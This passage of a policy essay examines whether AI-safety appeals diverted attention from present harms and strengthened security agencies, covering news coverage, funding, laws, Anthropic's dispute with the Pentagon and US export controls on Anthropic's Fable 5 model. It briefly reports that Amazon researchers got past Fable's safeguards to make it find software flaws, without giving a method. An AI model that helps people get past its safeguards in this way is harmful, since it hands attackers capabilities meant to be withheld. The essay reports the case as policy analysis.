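| Environmental | 1.9% |

They used GPT-4o to sort the articles, and in a check of 1,060 items it put about 15% into a plainly wrong category. That error rate is too low to turn 7% into a majority. A more serious problem is that the figures combine the months before and after the 2023 appeals, so they can't show whether coverage of bias or surveillance would have been higher without the appeals. The figures also give equal weight to a front-page story and a short item inside the paper.

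*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares media coverage before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share of language about danger rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, an increase of about a quarter. Unexplained references to "AI risks" also became more common. This gives the critics some support, because a reader warned about unspecified risks learns nothing about a biased hiring system. But the comparison doesn't show that the appeals caused these changes, since ChatGPT was released four months before the pause letter.

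News outlets also differ in what they mean by safety. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that left-leaning American outlets mostly covered safety as a problem of unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and loss of control.

### Where the money and the laws went

Work on existential risk has attracted more money than work on AI's present harms, but it does not seem to have taken funding away from that work. The Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three. Both grants were worth more per year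 than the foundation's 2021 grants to the same groups, and that November ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on present harms. The institute's money came mostly from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021, before any of the appeals, and there is little reason to think that the donor would otherwise have spent it on algorithmic bias.

Studies of parliamentary debate comparable to those of news coverage are hard to find, but some legislators did hear the distraction argument. A House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the distraction argument, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of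 control, and only one with harm to society. The British government answered that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation.

Enacted laws, however, lean towards present harms rather than catastrophe. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems. Biden's executive order covered discrimination, fraud and lost jobs as well as frontier models. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. By the end of that year most American states had laws against sexual deepfakes, but only California and New York had passed laws on frontier models. These examples are not a count of all AI laws by type of harm, and they are better evidence about deepfakes than about labour or copyright, where Congress has done very little.

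The main threat to laws against biased decisions has come from people who want less regulation of every kind. The Trump administration never cited the danger of extinction to justify its campaign against state AI laws, including Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In Europe, the delays that Kayser-Bril complained about took effect in July 2026, the National Law Review reported. They postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, stayed in force. A critic could fairly say this pattern fits the distraction argument, but the same package also banned AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented.

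## Does safety language give power to security agencies?

Warnings of catastrophe could change which part of a government deals with AI. Officials who see AI as a threat to survival may leave it to intelligence agencies and defence ministries, and accept more secrecy and haste from them than they would from a consumer regulator. Political scientists call this process securitisation.

### How a subject becomes a security matter

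Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Somebody first declares that a threat could destroy something people value, such as a nation or a species, and that the normal rules can't deal with it. The book calls this a securitising move. It succeeds only if a parliament, the voters or another audience that can permit exceptional measures accepts the claim. Those measures might be secret orders, emergency spending or limits on people's rights.

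The theory doesn't require the danger to be real. Governments have suspended rights over threats that turned out to be imaginary, yet they leave road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year, to transport departments. Buzan and his co-authors usually thought it better to return a subject to ordinary politics, where people can argue about it openly. Rita Floyd replied in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that exceptional measures can be right if the threat is real and the measures do less harm than the alternatives.

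The 2023 extinction statement clearly presented AI as a security threat by comparing it with dangers that governments already treat as security matters, but it asked for no exceptional measures. The other four appeals mostly called for regulators, laws and treaties, which belong to ordinary politics.

Others did ask for exceptional measures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would eventually run the development of superintelligence, and he wanted the laboratories secured against Chinese spies. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people. Both expected AI to become enormously powerful, as the signers of the appeals did, but concluded that America should build it first.

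The audience matters less in Washington than the theory implies. Congress long ago gave presidents broad powers over exports, military purchasing and industrial production, so an official can often act without persuading anybody outside the administration. In 2023, for example, Joe Biden based his reporting rule for frontier models on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Congress had not passed an AI law he could use instead.

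### The critics' case

The most detailed argument is in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They start from how engineers judge dangerous machines. Regulators decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and the manufacturer has to show that its product stays below that level. American aviation guidance, for example, expects catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

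Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced the usual tests for military equipment with weaker tests and vaguer terms, which they call "safety revisionism". They say the companies then use fear of a race with China, or of extinction, to justify adopting AI quickly in the armed forces. In their view, a language model that would fail the usual tests can be approved because officials worry more about falling behind. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which they wrote with Meredith Whittaker, objected that attention to AI-designed biological weapons left out existing military uses of AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets.

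They are right about how the word "safe" is used. When an AI company calls a model safe, it often means that the model will refuse to help a user make a weapon. Such refusals don't show how often the model would pick the wrong building for an air strike. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 also fits their account. In it, he gave the AI Safety Institute a role in testing models for security risks and told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster.

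Their account of the cause is weaker. The Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, in 2017, long before any of the appeals. Many of the officials who push hardest for military AI, including those in the Trump administration, also dismiss talk of extinction.

### What only a state can do

Supporters of the agencies' involvement reply to critics that dealing with some dangers requires secret knowledge and legal powers that companies and universities lack. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. American law treats information about their design as secret even if a private person works it out, so a company can't properly test by itself whether its model reveals such information. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear physics from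 harmless ones.

The argument also applies to cyberattacks, because intelligence agencies know which software flaws hostile countries are exploiting. It is a little weaker for biological weapons, because much of the relevant science is published in journals, though only governments can inspect laboratories or stop a shipment of equipment at a border.

However, intelligence agencies also break into other countries' computers. An agency may test a model before release to look for dangers to the public, but it also learns early how it could use the model itself. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026). That is a sensible period for testing, but it would also give an agency up to a month's head start in using the model.

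### The renamed institutes and the military exemption

Two name changes in 2025 look like textbook securitisation. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle also said the institute's work wouldn't change. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed his country's institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, like Kyle, did not need a new law to do so.

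The renamed institutes are poor evidence that safety language had become powerful. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. "Safety" had become a liability in dealings with Washington, and "security" was easier to defend. Lutnick even complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security".

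In 2023 the head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, was already on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the British institute. Both institutes stayed in civilian departments, and neither gained power over companies. The main loss was the work on bias, which supports the critics' complaint that "security" covers fewer harms to ordinary people than "safety" does.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The official reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already excluded military systems, and the Council added national security in December 2022, three months before the pause letter, so the appeals did not cause the exemption. Oddly, the Act imposes strict duties on companies that sell software for sorting job applications but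 none on those that sell software to armies for selecting targets. If an army passes its system to the police, the Act applies to it.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In early 2026 Anthropic used the language of safety to restrict a security agency, the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Anthropic's Claude models, but the company refused to let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

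In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their companies to refuse the same two uses. On 27 February, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", though Sam Altman said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

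On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work. The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on risks from "an adversary" | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on risks from "any person" |
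| Did Anthropic's restrictions count as a supply-chain risk? | No, the law requires hostile conduct | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, the dispute was about the contract |

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports the California court's finding on retaliation. The two courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive, so it's too simple to say that the department retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. But excluding a supplier from all defence work goes well beyond what a customer usually does when the two can't agree terms.

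The law in the D.C. Circuit case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and two of the three judges decided that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, any developer that trains a model to be safer can legally make it a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked.

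Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and that Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, supported it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would agree, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

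A think tank close to Trump sided with the Pentagon in a brief that quoted Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Critics of safety talk would expect this, because a company that calls its product a threat to the world makes it easier to argue that the state should control that product. But the brief came eight months after Hegseth's decision, so it can't explain that decision.

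Anthropic's refusal limited only what the Pentagon could do with Anthropic's models. The Pentagon still had OpenAI as a supplier, and no law stopped it from asking other companies for what Anthropic had refused.

### Slowing at home and chip controls on China

Dario Amodei calls for more state power as part of his case for caution. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that democracies could develop AI a little more carefully if they denied chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, above all China. In his view, export controls would slow China for a few years and give American companies more time to work on safety.

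The more export controls slow Chinese companies, the more American companies can slow down without shrinking their lead. In an invented example, America leads by six months of normal progress. If American companies slow to 80% of their usual speed for a year, they make 9.6 months of progress while Chinese companies make 12, so the lead shrinks to 3.6 months. If export controls also hold Chinese companies to 80%, the lead stays at six months.

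This answers the most common objection to slowing down, that China would carry on. But it makes domestic safety depend on beating China. Amodei's September essay also calls for global cooperation, but Chinese officials have little reason to trust a partner that is trying to hold them back, unless Washington offers to relax the controls in return.

Controls on chips also need officials who can find out where the chips go. In 2025, members of Congress proposed that exported chips carry a way to check their location. Governments would need much the same ability to track chips to verify an international pause, so campaigners can't easily ask for a verified slowdown while objecting to all such tracking.

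The American controls on advanced chips began in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and all five appeals. Shortly before that, the Commerce Department had stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China by sending it an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly on chips. In June 2026 the department used one against Anthropic.

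### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic, the letter required it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

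The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and made the model find software flaws. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the researchers had obtained a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too.

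Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But it also reported that government testers at CAISI considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, and making that claim falsely would have been risky. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision had followed the government's own evaluation of the risks, but he gave no details. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

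The legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter applied to foreigners from every country but cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. It's also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, since the model never leaves the company's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

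On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for its research.

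The government therefore gained influence from the dispute without a new law or a court ruling. Trump's June order had made early testing voluntary, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part. The White House had also told OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests this influence extended beyond one unpopular company.

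Anthropic had called for a similar power days before the letter, though Amodei wanted it to depend on an independent assessment and include protection against political favouritism. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company repeated that it supported such a power under a fair and open legal process, and said the government had not followed one. Someone worried about securitisation would answer that governments rarely accept a new power with all the conditions its supporters attach.

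### An intelligence chief in charge

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has since met the companies that signed the White House Accord. Its head, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and oversees the country's intelligence agencies. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, who had publicly argued its case against Anthropic.

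The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. It must also examine how companies report AI breaches and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has. The announcement gave it no authority to license or stop a model.

Clayton's appointment matters mostly because it affects what advice the government hears and from whom. Intelligence agencies work in secret and concentrate on foreign rivals. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and an official with that priority is unlikely to recommend slowing down. But he also ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how a civilian regulator writes rules and audits companies. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports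 that the force will also consult consumers, religious groups and public-interest organisations.

### Did the appeals cause any of this?

| Measure | Legal basis | Reason officials gave | Likely influence of the appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU military exemption, 2021–22 | Article 2 of the AI Act | National security belongs to member states | None, because it came first |
| British institute renamed, February 2025 | Minister's decision | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Slight; the 2023 statement had helped to create the institute |
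| American institute renamed, June 2025 | Commerce secretary's decision | Innovation and national security standards | Slight |
| Anthropic excluded from defence work, March 2026 | Two procurement laws | Claude might refuse military tasks | None |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export control law | Risk from spreading the models | Little; company warnings may have mattered |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Presidential announcement | American leadership, with a review of risks | Some, through the debate that led to the Accord |

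Officials mostly acted because of what they thought a model could do, or because of a dispute with a particular company. They did not cite an open letter in any of the official reasons in the table. The companies' own warnings have the strongest link to the officials' actions. In the spring, Anthropic had said that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. An official who believed that had good reason to worry when Amazon got past the safeguards on that model's successor.

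People still disagree about whether the capability in June was dangerous. If Sacks was right, the controls might pass Floyd's test, since a short shutdown does less harm than a wave of cyberattacks. But if Anthropic was right, anyone could have got the same help from a cheaper model, and the shutdown hurt Anthropic's customers without protecting anybody.

The lack of ordinary AI law explains officials' use of security powers better than safety language does. Biden used a wartime production law and Lutnick used a rule about foreign spies because Congress had given them nothing more suitable. The appeals' signers had asked for laws, so it is hard to blame them for what officials did without any. But campaigners should expect presidents to keep using emergency powers if they keep calling AI an emergency and Congress keeps failing to act.

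### Limiting the power

Courts were a slow safeguard. The software company Legion Legaltech challenged the Fable controls on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew them a week later. Anthropic waited almost seven months for the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Pentagon's ban. Judges also tend to trust the government on national security. In Anthropic's case, the majority accepted Hegseth's judgement that he needed a "clean break" from the company and didn't have to examine each use of Claude separately.

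Published criteria would help before a dispute reaches a judge. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. It would consider how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. Governments shouldn't adopt the scale as it stands, because the companies it will be used to judge are writing it. But even with a flawed public standard, officials would have to explain why they withdrew one model while similar ones stayed on sale.

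Secrecy is sometimes necessary, because a full explanation could teach criminals how to repeat an attack. Congress could let the Commerce Department act immediately on secret evidence, but make each order expire after a month unless the department published a summary of its reasons and showed the rest to a judge. This limit would mainly stop emergency orders from becoming permanent, and would not have shortened the 18-day shutdown in June.

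Putting a civilian regulator in charge offers only limited protection. The Commerce Department, which sent the Fable letter, is a civilian department. Scientists won civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, but the act that established it also imposed strict secrecy on nuclear research. In 1954 the civilian commission that the act had created revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

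Separating the officials who test models from those who want to use them may matter more. Congress could let CAISI's testers read classified intelligence but forbid them to give early access to models to agencies that carry out cyberattacks. Those agencies would object that they need to know what an enemy could soon do with the same model. A written report from the testers would meet most of that need without giving the agencies the model.
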